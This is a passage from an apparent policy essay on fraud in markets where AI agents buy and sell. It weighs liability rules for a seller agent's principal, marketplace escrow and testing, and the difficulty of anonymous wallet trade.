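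A correlation between countries can't show that regulation causes distrust, and agents don't form civic attitudes as people do. Something similar could still happen in their markets. After a wave of fraud, principals might demand that agents buy only from approved sellers, and the agents would then never learn whether most newcomers were honest.

### Which measures are worth taking now?

Governments should probably start with clear rules about who is liable. Such rules cost honest traders little until something goes wrong, whereas compulsory registration costs everyone money from the first day. A rule could make a selling agent's principal responsible for the agent's promises, including those the principal didn't know about. It would work best for purchases large enough to justify arbitration and for sellers that buyers can identify.

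Marketplaces are better placed to handle smaller purchases. They can hold a new seller's earnings until buyers have had time to complain, and pay refunds from that money, which Eachnet couldn't do. They can also charge sellers for a test and publish the result. Developers can add what their own agents learn. Competition gives marketplaces and developers some reason to do this without a law.

Trade between anonymous wallets is the hardest case, because there is no marketplace to intervene and often no one to sue. Payments between agents are still so small in total that even a modest compulsory scheme could cost more than the fraud it prevented. Governments would have a stronger reason to impose one if this trade grew large and buyers could show they were losing money to sellers nobody could identify.
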